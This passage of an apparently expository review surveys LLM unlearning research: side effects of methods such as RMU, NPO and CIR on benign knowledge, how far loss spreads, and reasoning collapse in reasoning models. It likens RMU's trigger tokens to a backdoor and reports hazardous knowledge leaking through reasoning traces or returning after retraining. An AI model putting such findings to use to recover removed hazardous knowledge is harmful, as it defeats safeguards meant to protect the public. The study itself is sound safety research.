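A model that had only forgotten a fact would probably write a fluent wrong answer or admit that it didn't know. After unlearning with RMU, the model's answers to the adjacent questions lost about as much fluency as accuracy, with both scores falling from above 4.8 to below 3 on a five-point scale. This suggests that something in the questions disrupts the model, whether or not it still has the knowledge.

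In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) think individual words cause the disruption. RMU trains the model to produce scrambled activations for every token in the forget texts, including ordinary ones. They compare this to a backdoor attack, in which an attacker poisons the training data so that a hidden trigger changes the model's output. Here the forget set is the poisoned data, and its tokens become the triggers. A single one of these tokens in a harmless question can be enough to disrupt the answer.

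They model the trigger as small random noise of variance $\eta$ added to the model's internal representation of the question. The change in the output then follows a normal distribution with covariance $\eta J^\top J$, where $J$ measures how strongly the output responds to the representation. The disruption therefore grows with the size of the noise and with the model's sensitivity to it. To reduce it, they add random noise to the representations of the retain texts during training, so that the model learns to answer properly despite the noise. They report that this makes unlearned models significantly more robust without weakening the forgetting, which suggests that some knowledge holes are avoidable.

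In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) used RMU to make a small Llama model forget the 1986 Challenger disaster. When they asked it which letter in the word "Challenger" is the first to appear twice, it repeated the word "Answer". The model failed on every capitalised "Challenger" in their tests but had no problem with "challenger" in lower case.

If a trigger word causes the failure, the model may still have the knowledge, and rephrasing the question might recover it. Someone asking about the Challenger Deep, the deepest point in the ocean, could call it the bottom of the Mariana Trench. Rephrasing would help a virologist much less, because she can hardly ask about her work without using the vocabulary of virology papers.

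### A larger test with unselected questions

Peleg and colleagues also provide evidence that doesn't depend on a search for failures. They made models forget four topics one after another: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. They then asked questions the models should still have been able to answer. Some were about closely related subjects, such as the Challenger shuttle's first flight. Others copied the form of a forgotten question or shared a word with it, and some tested general knowledge. None of the test questions had appeared in training.

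The table shows their results for Ministral-3-3B, a small model from Mistral. JensUn and its successor JensUn++ train a model to refuse questions about the forgotten topic and to match the original model's output on everything else.

| Ministral-3-3B | MMLU | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.3 | 53.1 |
| with PDU | 67.0 | 42.2 |
| with NPO | 66.0 | 41.4 |
| with GradDiff | 65.6 | 39.9 |
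| with JensUn++ | 64.5 | 50.1 |
| with JensUn | 64.1 | 47.9 |

A developer who chose a method by its MMLU score would pick PDU, which lost 11 points of retained knowledge, and reject JensUn++, which lost three. Peleg and colleagues used a sample of 2,000 questions, so the MMLU differences are mostly noise and can't guide the choice. On a Llama model of similar size, NPO again left MMLU almost unchanged, at 58.2 compared with 58.0, but lowered retained knowledge by ten points. PDU lost only 1.4 points on that model, so the gap between MMLU and retained knowledge depends on the model as well as the method.

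They also show that reusing training questions as a test can hide the loss. After NPO removed knowledge of the Challenger disaster from the Llama model, the model's score on the retain questions it had trained on rose from 27.7 to 76.5, but its score on new questions about more distant subjects fell from 47.6 to 38.0.

The JensUn++ result partly supports the optimists, because most of the loss disappeared once the training data included examples from just outside the forgotten topic. But the forgotten topics were four sets of 25 facts, and listing everything that borders on the Salem witch trials is much easier than listing everything that borders on offensive security.

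### Attempts to fill the holes

The obvious way to repair knowledge holes is to train the model on the questions that expose them. Ko and colleagues tried this on the LLMU model in two ways. Ordinary training raised the average adjacent grade from 3.45 to 7.49, slightly above the original model, but harmful replies rose from zero to 10 per cent. Training the model to match a reference model's output probabilities raised the grade to 7.23 and brought harmful replies back to 90 per cent. The unlearning had evidently left much of the harmful knowledge in place, since training on questions about harmless subjects was enough to bring back harmful replies.

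Another search found new holes in both repaired models. Before any repair, 89.4 per cent of the latent answers got the lowest grade. In the new search, 65.5 per cent did after ordinary training and 15 per cent did after matching. The matched model, which had fewer new holes, had also recovered nearly all its harmful behaviour.

Ko and colleagues then replaced most of the 817 TruthfulQA questions in the retain set with 600 latent and 100 adjacent ones and unlearned again, continuing each time until harmful replies stopped. This only partly helped with the added questions. The average grade on the 600 latent ones rose from 1.11 to 2.25, which is still very poor. They repeated the cycle twice more with newly found questions, and the average grade on the full adjacent set went from 3.45 to 6.15, then to 2.45 and 4.66. Each round of repairs also produced new latent failures, which they call an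 "onion effect".

These experiments are weaker evidence than they look. Three separate runs of LLMU in the grader check differed by about as much as these rounds did, so some of the rise and fall may be chance. The search can also find latent failures in a barely altered model, so new ones are to be expected. Ko and colleagues tried the repairs only on LLMU, one of the cruder methods, so we don't know whether RMU's failures would be as hard to repair. The return of harmful replies after the first kind of repair is harder to dismiss.

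They conclude that developers need to predict which benign knowledge is at risk before unlearning begins. *PreUnlearn* (2026) takes up this idea by auditing forget sets for likely damage.

Another approach trains the model to give invented facts in place of the unwanted ones. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026) compared methods at equal levels of forgetting and found that this approach did several times as much damage to unrelated knowledge as the alternatives. Models trained this way also made up more answers on subjects outside the target, which is a problem for a research assistant.

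### An automated search for changes in behaviour

Ko and colleagues searched for bad answers. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) looked for any difference between a model and its altered version, and their results are much more reassuring.

Pope and colleagues give both models the same prompts, grouped by topic. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of replies and proposes a description of how the two models differ. A second language model then tests the description on new replies without knowing which model wrote them. The researchers keep a description only if it separates the two models better than chance, after correcting for the number of descriptions tested. They measure this by AUC, the probability that a random reply from one model fits the description better than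 a random reply from the other. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

Pope and colleagues applied this to a version of Llama-2-7B that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. On prompts about personality and values, none of 135 descriptions passed the test. On TruthfulQA, fewer than one in 15 did on average. More passed on BOLD, a collection of prompts designed to draw out stereotypes, where about 10 of 50 did. On those prompts, the unlearned model more often left blanks, gave vague answers or assigned people the wrong roles. The strongest of these differences had an AUC of only 0.644, and Pope's team describes the impact as mild.

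The method is sensitive enough to make this result informative. When Pope and colleagues secretly instructed a model to adopt one of 36 personas, the search identified the persona in every run. It also detected side effects from a much smaller change, an edit to ten facts in a Llama model's weights. The edited model kept drifting towards Albania and the Soviet Union, apparently because one of the edits concerned Tirana, the Albanian capital. By comparison, the Harry Potter model had changed very little.

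This is good evidence that removing a narrow subject can leave a model's typical behaviour almost intact. It is consistent with the evidence of knowledge holes, because Pope and colleagues sampled typical replies and acknowledge that their method can miss rare failures. Harry Potter also overlaps far less with the rest of human knowledge than virology does with medicine. And none of their three prompt collections focuses on science, so a model could have lost the ability to discuss influenza surveillance with almost no effect on its results.

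## How far the loss spreads from the removed subject

Researchers disagree about whether unlearning damages only subjects close to the removed one or unrelated subjects too, and about whether better training data can limit the damage. RMU did its worst measured damage in virology and computer security, which both border on the knowledge that Li and colleagues wanted to remove. The knowledge holes it left were also mostly close to virology. Damage to unrelated subjects would affect everyone who uses the model, but if the damage stays close to the removed subject, a developer can predict which users it will affect, and a materials scientist can ignore the removal of bioweapons knowledge.

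### Perplexity on near and distant subjects

*PreUnlearn* tested how far the loss spreads using 100 forget sets. It sorted Wikipedia passages into ten clusters by subject and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each cluster. After each removal, it measured perplexity on the forget set, on other passages from the same cluster, and on passages from the other nine clusters. It did this with two models (Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B) and three unlearning methods (gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL). UNDIAL trains a model to imitate its own output with the unwanted tokens made less likely.

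In all six combinations, the average damage was greatest on the forget set, smaller on the same subject and smallest on distant subjects. With gradient ascent on Llama, perplexity rose to 5.20 times its original value on the forget set, 3.80 times on the same subject and 2.42 times on distant subjects. The last figure means that, on distant subjects, the geometric average of the model's probability for the correct next token fell to about 41 per cent of its original value.

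The researchers also used multiple-choice questions based on the passages to check whether this model had lost the ability to answer questions it could answer before. The perplexity figures reported with this check differ slightly from the main ones.

| Questions about | Perplexity, multiple of original | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The forget set | 4.97 | 61.4 | 52.1 | 9.3 |
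| The same subject | 3.49 | 57.9 | 54.3 | 3.6 |
| Distant subjects | 2.31 | 59.0 | 56.2 | 2.9 |

Accuracy fell barely more on the same subject than on distant ones, and the 0.7-point gap could easily be due to chance. Gradient ascent was also poor at removing the targeted knowledge. The model lost 15 per cent of its correct answers about the texts it was supposed to forget and 5 per cent of its correct answers about everything else.

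Gradient ascent is close to a worst case, since nothing in it protects other text. NPO and UNDIAL did far less damage, but they also removed far less. They raised perplexity on the forget set to only between 1.05 and 1.65 times the original, whereas gradient ascent raised Qwen's to 12.85 times. A method that barely changes the model will have few side effects, so a fair comparison has to account for how much each method removed.

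### The collateral damage ratio

*PreUnlearn* uses such a measure. For a forget set $f$ and some other set of texts $e$, the collateral damage ratio is

$$\rho_{f,e} = \frac{\log\left(\text{PPL}_e^{\text{after}} / \text{PPL}_e^{\text{before}}\right)}{\log\left(\text{PPL}_f^{\text{after}} / \text{PPL}_f^{\text{before}}\right)}.$$

The ratio is the extra prediction loss per token on the other texts divided by the extra loss on the forget set. A perfectly selective method scores 0, and one that damages everything equally scores 1. A score above 1 means loss rose more on the other texts than on the forget set.

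The main figures for Llama under gradient ascent give

$$\rho_{\text{same}} = \frac{\ln 3.80}{\ln 5.20} = \frac{1.335}{1.649} \approx 0.81, \qquad \rho_{\text{distant}} = \frac{\ln 2.42}{\ln 5.20} = \frac{0.884}{1.649} \approx 0.54.$$

So more than half of the damage per token reached subjects unrelated to the forget set. The perplexities from the accuracy check give almost the same ratios, 0.78 and 0.52. These are ratios of averages, and the average of the 100 individual ratios could differ somewhat.

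Gradient ascent looks more selective when measured by drops in accuracy instead of the logarithms. The ratios are then 3.6/9.3, or 0.39, for the same subject and 2.9/9.3, or 0.31, for distant ones. The two measures may differ because a model can become less certain and still pick the right answer. Both show damage beyond the removed subject.

Small changes in perplexity are not enough to show that NPO and UNDIAL confine their damage to the removed subject. Suppose a method raised perplexity by 10 per cent on the forget set and by 5 per cent on distant subjects. The absolute damage would be tiny, but the ratio would be 0.51, about as bad as for gradient ascent. Training for longer to forget more would probably increase the damage to distant subjects too.

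### A finer scale of distance around hazardous biology

*PreUnlearn* used only ten clusters of Wikipedia passages, which is a coarse scale, and did not test RMU. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, measured how far the loss spreads from hazardous biology for eight methods, including RMU. They took 584 topics from the WMDP biology questions and ranked Wikipedia articles by their similarity to each topic. A language model then wrote 352,961 questions from the articles. For influenza B virus, the closest articles are about other flu viruses. Herd immunity and DNA sequencing rank between 250th and 500th, and beyond that the list gradually moves to subjects such as database software.

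On Llama-3-8B, all eight unlearning methods reduced accuracy most on topics close to the removed ones. With most methods, accuracy recovered on more distant topics, but with GradDiff and TAR it stayed well below the original model's at every distance. Rinberg and colleagues report that all eight methods caused some loss even on distant topics. Earlier reports scored the same unlearned models on MMLU and found very little loss.

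They also ran ELM, which trains a model to imitate one that lacks the knowledge, on models from four families with 7 to 34 billion parameters. The curves of damage against distance were nearly identical across these models, as were the curves for RMU on the models where they tried it. If the spread depends mainly on the method, results from small models may be informative about larger ones, though extending the pattern to a frontier assistant is still an inference.

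One result from Rinberg and colleagues seems to point the other way. The unlearned models did much better on questions about the nearest neighbours than on the WMDP questions, so the damage at first fell very steeply with distance from the removed subject. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that the methods suppress particular wordings more than the underlying concepts. This can't be the whole explanation for RMU, because Li and colleagues trained it on research papers and never on the WMDP questions.

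The new questions may also have made the gap look larger than it is. The correct answer was B or C in 82 per cent of them, so a model that always chose C would score 44 per cent without any knowledge of the subject. Rinberg and colleagues argue that this does not affect comparisons, since the original and unlearned models answer the same questions. But the skew still raises the score of a model that has lost the knowledge and favours B or C, which would hide some of the loss.

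### Predicting the damage before it happens

If the damage depends on distance, a developer might be able to predict it from the texts alone. *PreUnlearn* tried to predict the collateral damage ratio from 80 features of the forget set, the other texts and the relation between them. It used three standard prediction models and tested each on subjects left out of its training data.

They report the result as R², the share of the variation that a forecast accounts for, where 1 is perfect. When they left out one subject at a time, the best of the three prediction models reached 0.53 to 0.87, depending on the language model and the unlearning method. On a tenth subject that they had set aside from the start, the best reached 0.58 to 0.89. These ranges slightly overstate how well a developer could forecast, because they use the best prediction model's scores and a developer would not know in advance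 which model that was. For Qwen under gradient ascent, the three prediction models scored from 0.26 to 0.75 on the tenth subject.

The most useful feature was the distance between the centres of the two sets of texts in an embedding, a map that places passages with similar meanings close together. The damage was smaller when the centres were further apart. The similarity of the centres and the relative length of the passages also helped. So did the make-up of the forget set, since long passages that resembled one another tended to do more harm. Features of the other texts alone mattered less.

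A developer might care less about the exact ratio than about which subjects are most likely to be damaged. The published figures conflict on how well this can be predicted. In one comparison, the rank correlation between predicted and actual damage is as high as 0.93 for gradient ascent and never below 0.51. In another, which covers only Llama and describes the same testing procedure, it is between 0.54 and 0.59 for all three methods. Predictions based only on the distance and similarity of the centres gave correlations of 0.35 to 0.60. Even predictions with the lower correlations would help a developer decide where to test first and which subjects to add to the retain set, but they would not justify skipping the tests.

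### Several kinds of nearness

Two texts can also be similar in form even when their subjects are unrelated. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (Bushipaka, 2025), a study of how to sample training data, distinguishes direct neighbours of a forgotten fact, indirect neighbours, and questions that only share its form. If a model has to forget when the Italian humanist Benedetto Varchi was born, a fact about Petrarch would be an indirect neighbour, and "When was Donald Trump born?" would be a question of the same form. The paper cites earlier work in which performance dropped most on questions of the same form.

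Peleg and colleagues separated these kinds of nearness in SUITE, their set of training and test questions for four forgotten topics. Each topic has 16 tiers of questions, ordered by distance from it. For the Challenger disaster, the closest tier covers the shuttle itself, and more distant tiers cover other shuttles, other accidents and other space missions. A separate group of questions copies the form of a forgotten question. For example, "How many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger break apart?" becomes a question about how long Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres. Another group shares only a word with the topic, such as questions about the Challenger Deep.

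They first trained a small Llama model on a coarse version of the data. Its retain questions covered related subjects, but none were about the shuttle, and none shared a form or a word with the forget questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after the model unlearned the disaster.

| Method | The shuttle itself | More distant tiers (6 to 15) | Same form | Shared word | General knowledge |
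|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.0 | 47.6 | 36 | 70 | 86 |
| GradDiff | 0.0 | 18.8 | 6 | 42 | 64 |
| PDU | 12.0 | 34.0 | 20 | 64 | 87 |
| NPO | 16.0 | 38.0 | 26 | 58 | 85 |
| RMU | 0.0 | 44.8 | 34 | 56 | 84 |
| JensUn | 0.0 | 43.2 | 24 | 64 | 88 |
| JensUn++ | 0.0 | 43.2 | 36 | 70 | 87 |

Every method lowered the score on the shuttle by at least 28 points, and four erased all of the model's knowledge of it. The scores in this column are all multiples of four, as they would be with 25 questions, so one answer is probably worth four points. A change in one answer is far too small to explain these losses.

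Beyond the shuttle, the methods differed greatly. GradDiff damaged everything, including general knowledge. JensUn and JensUn++ lost 4.4 points on the more distant tiers. JensUn's damage mostly stayed close to the removed topic, the Challenger accident, but it damaged knowledge of the shuttle as if the developer had asked to remove that too.

RMU shows the same pattern, but it removed little of the model's knowledge of the disaster. When Peleg and colleagues reversed the questions, giving the answer and asking which event it belonged to, the RMU model still got every one right. When asked about the letters in "Challenger", it repeated the word "Answer". This also came from the coarse training, in which "Challenger" appeared only in the forget set. JensUn++ was the only method whose model answered that question correctly.

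### Drawing the boundary more finely

The best evidence that a developer can contain the damage comes from training on the full SUITE data. The retain set now included some questions from the closest eleven tiers, along with questions of the same form or with a shared word. The test used different questions, and the five most distant tiers did not appear in training. In the next table, the retain score is the average over all retained questions. A fact counts as recoverable if any version of a question about it still elicits the answer.

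| Method | Retain score, coarse data | Retain score, full data | Facts recoverable, coarse data | Facts recoverable, full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.1 | 51.1 | 100% | 100% |
| GradDiff | 23.8 | 45.2 | 16% | 4% |
| PDU | 39.5 | 46.8 | 92% | 36% |
| NPO | 40.8 | 39.8 | 96% | 12% |
| RMU | 46.9 | 49.8 | 100% | 100% |
| JensUn | 45.7 | 49.1 | 12% | 0% |
| JensUn++ | 47.1 | 50.5 | 4% | 0% |

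With the full data, GradDiff's loss shrank from 27.3 points to 5.9, and it forgot more as well. Its poor result with the coarse data was mostly due to a lack of good examples. NPO's retain score did not improve with the full data, but it removed most of the facts for about the same loss, whereas with the coarse data it had left 96 per cent of them recoverable. RMU's high retain score means little, since every fact remained recoverable.

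Peleg and colleagues designed JensUn++ to make further use of such data. It pairs each retain question with a forget question of the same form, so that the model has to tell them apart by meaning. They found that this pairing helped the other methods too. In its loss, half of the weight falls on the first token of a reply, because a wrong start tends to spoil the rest. JensUn++ also keeps either goal from dominating. Early in training the pressure to forget is far stronger than the pressure to retain, and later the reverse holds, so at each step it multiplies the forget loss by

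$$\alpha = \frac{\lVert g_r \rVert}{\lVert g_f \rVert + \epsilon},$$

where $g_r$ and $g_f$ are the gradients of the retain and forget losses with respect to the model's output scores, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Using the full data reduces the spread, but some damage remains in the closest tier, where the benign and unwanted facts are hardest to separate. When the Llama model unlearned all four topics in turn, always with the full data, its average score on that tier fell from 44.0 to 38.7 with JensUn++, 30.7 with PDU and 17.3 with GradDiff. Across three models, JensUn++ lowered the score on that tier by between 2.7 and 9.4 points. Peleg and colleagues say that closing this gap needs more research.

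### Harmless questions in the wrong company

Real prompts often mix the removed subject with others, as when someone pastes in a paper on a dangerous pathogen and then asks a routine question about statistics. Even a finely drawn retain set is built on the assumption that each prompt falls either inside or outside the removed subject. *RA²* (Ling, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested mixed prompts by placing a WMDP example before an ordinary MMLU question and grading only the answer to the MMLU question.

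The RMU model scored 56.4 per cent on MMLU under normal conditions and 29.4 per cent when a WMDP example came before the question, which is not far above guessing. A version of RMU with added adversarial training scored 57.5 per cent without the example and 24.6 per cent with it. Any model may lose a few points when an irrelevant question comes first, so unlearning need not account for the whole drop. But the replies suggest serious damage. The RMU model answered correctly when asked which pigment makes plants green, but when the same question followed a preface with terms such as "biosecurity", it replied "This is a saaaa".

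Chlorophyll is only distantly related to bioweapons, and the model clearly retained information about it. The distance between subjects therefore only partly predicts which users are at risk. A user with a harmless question can be affected because the rest of the prompt touches on the removed field.

Ling and colleagues blame the random point to which RMU sends the model's activations. When an ordinary question activates some of the same features, its activations go astray as well. Their own method, RA², moves the activations for forget texts towards the nearest ones that the model produces for retain texts. It first stores a collection of typical retain activations, or anchors, $r_j$. For a forget token with activation $u$, it then minimises

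$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attr}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\sum_{j} \alpha_j(u)\left(1 - \cos(u, r_j)\right)\right],$$

where the sum runs over the few nearest anchors and the weights $\alpha_j$ are larger for closer ones. A second term protects the retain texts, much as in RMU.

At a similar strength of forgetting, the RA² model scored 56.6 on MMLU normally and 43.0 when the WMDP example came before the question. When Ling and colleagues inserted related content into the question itself, RA² scored 55.7 and RMU scored 51.5. RA²'s 13.6-point drop from the preceding example is still large, but it is half of RMU's, so much of the damage came from a design choice in RMU.

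### Why unrelated facts suffer

Sondej and Yang offer an explanation for several of these results in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*. Suppose a developer wants a model to forget that the capital of France is Paris. Training can make the word "Paris" less likely by weakening that fact, but it can also weaken the model's grasp of what "capital" means or how a sentence continues after "is". Harmful and benign text share such general representations, and ordinary unlearning breaks them along with the target.

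The arithmetic of a weight update shows how this happens. A layer receives activations $a$, and training computes a gradient $g$ that indicates how its output should change. The update to the layer's weights is proportional to the product $g a^{\top}$. If another fact has activations $a'$ and gradient $g'$, the overlap between their updates at a single token is

$$\langle g a^{\top},\, g' a'^{\top} \rangle = (g \cdot g')\,(a \cdot a').$$

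The overlap is large when the two facts produce similar activations and similar gradients. Removing one fact then disturbs the other.

Sondej and Yang measured the overlap in a one-billion-parameter Llama model, on a scale where the update for the Paris fact itself scores 100 per cent. The fact that the capital of Spain is Madrid scored 84 per cent, while more distant facts, such as what salt contains, scored around 8 per cent. The Paris fact in Portuguese scored 4 per cent. The update therefore depended more on the wording of the sentence than on its meaning, which is consistent with the damage to questions of the same form in SUITE.

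An overlap of 8 per cent is small, but a developer who wants to remove a whole field has to remove many facts. Sondej and Yang point out that 100 such removals could add up to 800 per cent if their effects were independent, though they expect the true total to be lower. This would explain why *PreUnlearn* found damage on distant subjects. However, the 8 per cent figure measures how much the updates for a few short sentences overlap, not how many answers a model would lose.

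### Sparing what harmful and benign text share

CIR, the method that Sondej and Yang propose, removes the shared part before it calculates the update. It treats whatever is common across many texts as irrelevant to the target. For each layer that it trains, it finds the average activation $m$ and the main directions $p_1, \dots, p_k$ in which activations vary from text to text. It then subtracts both:

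$$a' = a - \left(a \cdot \frac{m}{\lVert m \rVert}\right)\frac{m}{\lVert m \rVert}, \qquad a_{\text{pure}} = a' - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (a' \cdot p_i)\,p_i.$$

The method removes directions from both the activations and the gradients, then builds the weight update from what is left. Sondej and Yang removed 24 directions from the activations and 36 from the gradients, and found that any number between 12 and 48 worked about equally well.

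The tests of CIR used Llama-3.1-8B and facts from the WMDP biology and cyber questions. Each run stopped once the prediction loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1 per cent. This is a very strict limit, since at a loss of 2 per token it would allow perplexity to rise by only 0.2 per cent.

The claim that CIR disrupts general performance 30 times less than older methods depends on the limits the researchers set. They let CIR raise the loss by 0.1 per cent and the older methods by 3 per cent, and 30 is the ratio between those limits. They raised the limit for the older methods because, at 0.1 per cent, none of them lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions by more than one point. A comparison at equal limits is more informative. In one parameter search, the researchers let every method raise the loss by 0.5 per cent, then retrained the model on related hazardous facts. Accuracy on the cyber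 questions ended at 37.4 per cent with CIR and 57.2 per cent with Circuit Breakers, an older method applied to the same layers.

Sondej and Yang also found a link between side effects and how long the removal lasts. In 50 runs, whatever the model forgot before the loss had risen by 0.1 per cent stayed forgotten after retraining, while most of what it forgot later came back. If they are right, collateral loss is a sign that the removal is shallow, and a developer need not accept more damage to get a more lasting result. TAR's poor scores on arithmetic suggest the opposite. The pattern may not hold for other methods, because all 50 runs used versions of CIR on cyber facts, and they chose the 0.1 per cent threshold by trial and error because the pattern held there.

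Part of CIR's success comes from its forget set. Sondej and Yang used three short sentences for each fact and left out anything not needed to express it, which they say greatly reduced the disruption. Having to write down every fact also limits the method. Their experiments covered 144 facts in biology and 203 in cyber, and they expect larger collections would take experts a great deal of work and be dangerous to publish.

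Loss on Wikipedia text also doesn't show whether the model can still help a virologist. Like the MMLU total, it could barely change even if the model became much worse at one subject. CIR also depends on the unwanted material being rare. Sondej and Yang warn that tendencies such as deceptiveness or power-seeking often rely on representations that are common in ordinary text, which CIR would leave unchanged.

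## Whether reasoning survives the removal of knowledge

A research assistant can look up facts it has lost, but it will not do much with them if it can no longer reason. Some people expect reasoning to survive unlearning because they see it as a general ability. On this view, solving an equation doesn't depend on knowing about viruses, so removing virology should leave algebra intact. Others point out that current models reason by writing long chains of thought, where an error at one step can spoil every step after it. Fan and colleagues' results on Qwen2.5-14B are consistent with both views, since the model could still solve arithmetic word problems after RMU but not after NPO.

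### Why reasoning models are a harder case

A reasoning model writes out its working, often at great length, in a reasoning trace before it answers. The developer has to remove the unwanted knowledge from the trace as well as the answer, because anyone who can read the trace can find the knowledge there.

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, applied RMU to two small models, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 14 billion, that had learned to reason from the output of DeepSeek-R1. They then used a separate language model to check the reasoning traces on the WMDP questions for leaks, counting any trace that added relevant facts, ruled out a wrong option or pointed to the right one. After RMU, both models answered about 31 per cent of the questions correctly, not far above guessing, but 20 per cent of the Llama model's traces and 31 per cent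 of the Qwen model's still leaked.

Wang and colleagues tried two simple remedies. One made the model start with an empty reasoning section, and the other penalised words such as "wait" that usually signal further thought. Neither reduced leaks by more than four percentage points, and the penalty lowered scores on competition mathematics by about six points.

The training therefore has to change how the model processes the trace itself. But the model also uses the trace to reason, since each new word depends on everything it has written so far. Reasoning about a virus contains many of the same connecting phrases as reasoning about a triangle, so scrambling the activations for one can disturb the other.

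### What R²MU protects

Wang and colleagues' own method, R²MU, adds two terms to RMU. For the first, they split each forget text into $N$ segments and have the model reason about each one. Training then pushes the activations for the resulting traces $r_i$ towards a random point, as RMU does for the forget texts themselves:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{unthink}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(r_i) - c\,\mathbf{u}\right\rVert^2\right].$$

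The second term protects reasoning. It uses LIMO, a collection of mathematics problems with worked solutions, and keeps the activations for those solutions close to the original model's:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CoT}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{LIMO}}\left[\left\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(r) - M_{\text{frozen}}(r)\right\rVert^2\right].$$

This is RMU's retain term with worked solutions in place of encyclopaedia articles. The table shows its effect in percentages. AIME 2024 is a difficult mathematics competition for school students, and MATH-500 is a sample of 500 problems from MATH. The aim is a low score in the first two columns.

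| Model | Traces that leak | WMDP answers | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, original | 72.5 | 61.8 | 33.3 | 86.0 | 38.9 | 53.0 |
| with RMU | 19.7 | 30.7 | 26.0 | 86.4 | 36.0 | 46.0 |
| with R²MU, no reasoning term | 1.0 | 32.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 45.6 |
| with R²MU | 1.0 | 30.9 | 33.3 | 84.2 | 40.4 | 46.4 |
| Qwen 14B, original | 86.5 | 75.7 | 53.3 | 93.8 | 50.0 | 73.4 |
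| with RMU | 31.2 | 30.6 | 33.3 | 72.9 | 40.5 | 68.2 |
| with R²MU, no reasoning term | 0.8 | 31.0 | 6.7 | 26.2 | 17.7 | 68.2 |
| with R²MU | 0.0 | 30.7 | 50.0 | 91.0 | 48.0 | 68.4 |

Plain RMU damaged the Qwen model's reasoning much more than the Llama model's. The Qwen model's average over the three reasoning tests fell from 65.7 to 48.9, about a quarter, and it solved roughly 105 fewer problems on MATH-500. The Llama model's average fell from 52.7 to 49.5. Its drop on AIME amounts to about two problems, because the test has only 30. The Qwen model is larger, but the two models come from different families, so size may not be the reason for the difference.

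Without the reasoning term, the Llama model scored zero on all three tests. GPQA Diamond questions have four choices, so guessing would score about 25 per cent, and a zero means the model had stopped giving usable answers. Yet its MMLU score was within half a point of the RMU model's.

With the term, the averages were 52.6 and 63.0, close to the originals. This is good evidence that reasoning can survive the removal of knowledge, at least when the training protects it. Two of the three reasoning tests are mathematics, as is LIMO, so the third, GPQA Diamond, is a better test of whether the protection extends beyond mathematics. On that test, the Qwen model lost only two points and the Llama model gained slightly. General knowledge was less well preserved, and MMLU still fell by five to seven points.

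The result also depends on how heavily the training weights the reasoning term. The Llama model's MATH-500 score rose from 40.0 to 84.2 as the weight increased from 0.25 to 1. A developer can easily tune this weight for mathematics, where answers are simple to check, but tuning it would be harder for skills such as designing experiments.

### Reasoning collapse

R²MU looks much worse in *REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, 2026), which tested it on questions about invented authors. Maccoby and Wang call it reasoning collapse when a model fails to write a coherent chain of thought and doesn't end its reasoning properly. When they asked an R²MU model what had inspired one of the invented authors to write about health, it repeated the words "to become" and never reached an answer.

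They used the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, trained on a version of TOFU with reasoning traces, and removed 1, 5 or 10 per cent of its invented authors. The table gives the range over the three removals. Utility combines several measures of answer quality on questions about the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts. The original model scored 0.787.

| Method | Answers that don't leak | Collapse, as a share of those answers | Utility |
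|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 19.0–37.5% | 3.9–46.7% | 0.757–0.770 |
| GradDiff | 10.3–25.0% | 0–4.9% | 0.702–0.729 |
| Gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting | 12.5–23.0% | 0–4.3% | 0.734–0.751 |
| Training to say "I don't know" | 16.5–67.5% | 7.4–48.4% | 0.631–0.660 |
| R²MU | 100% | 95.0–100% | 0.549–0.585 |
| REDaCT | 100% | 0% | 0.771–0.786 |

The collapse rates exclude answers that leaked, so some are higher than they would be across all questions. Gradient ascent's 46.7 per cent, for example, comes from 7 collapsed answers out of 15. The model leaked on the other 25 questions, so it collapsed on 17.5 per cent of all 40. R²MU's rates are unaffected because none of its answers leaked.

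The collapsed answers were also all about authors the model was meant to forget, so they don't count as collateral loss. The drop in utility does count, and for R²MU it was 26 to 30 per cent. That drop is compatible with Wang and colleagues' results if R²MU mainly preserves reasoning that resembles its mathematics data. *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) also found severe damage with R²MU, in models that handle images as well as text. The models often repeated "wait" without making progress. The other weight-changing methods in that comparison also lowered a measure of retained reasoning on every part of the test.

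Collapse could still affect harmless questions. Ling and colleagues showed that a reference to the removed subject earlier in a prompt can ruin the answer to an unrelated question. A reasoning model adds to its own context as it works, so it might introduce terms from the removed subject while solving a vaccine problem, even if the user never mentioned them. This is an inference, since the tests on invented authors don't measure how often it would happen.

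In *GUARD*, Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied why the reasoning fails to end. They found that R²MU disturbs the reasoning trace, and that this disturbance carries over to the marker that closes the reasoning and to the start of the answer. Other methods fail in different ways. Gradient ascent makes the right fact less likely without making a refusal more likely, so the model tends to invent a substitute. Training the model to refuse can change its answer while leaving the facts in its trace.

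Yan and colleagues conclude that training should show the model what to write instead. They use another language model to rewrite its reasoning traces so that they turn towards uncertainty and end in a refusal, then train the model on the rewritten traces. In tests on models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, they report that this method removes knowledge more effectively than earlier methods and preserves reasoning much better.

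*CiPO* (Li, Chen and Ding, 2026) also trains on replacement traces, but these contain coherent reasoning toward a false answer. It too reports that reasoning survives. The refusals would be better for a research assistant, since a convincing argument for a false conclusion is harder to catch than an admission of ignorance.

### Steering the model while it runs

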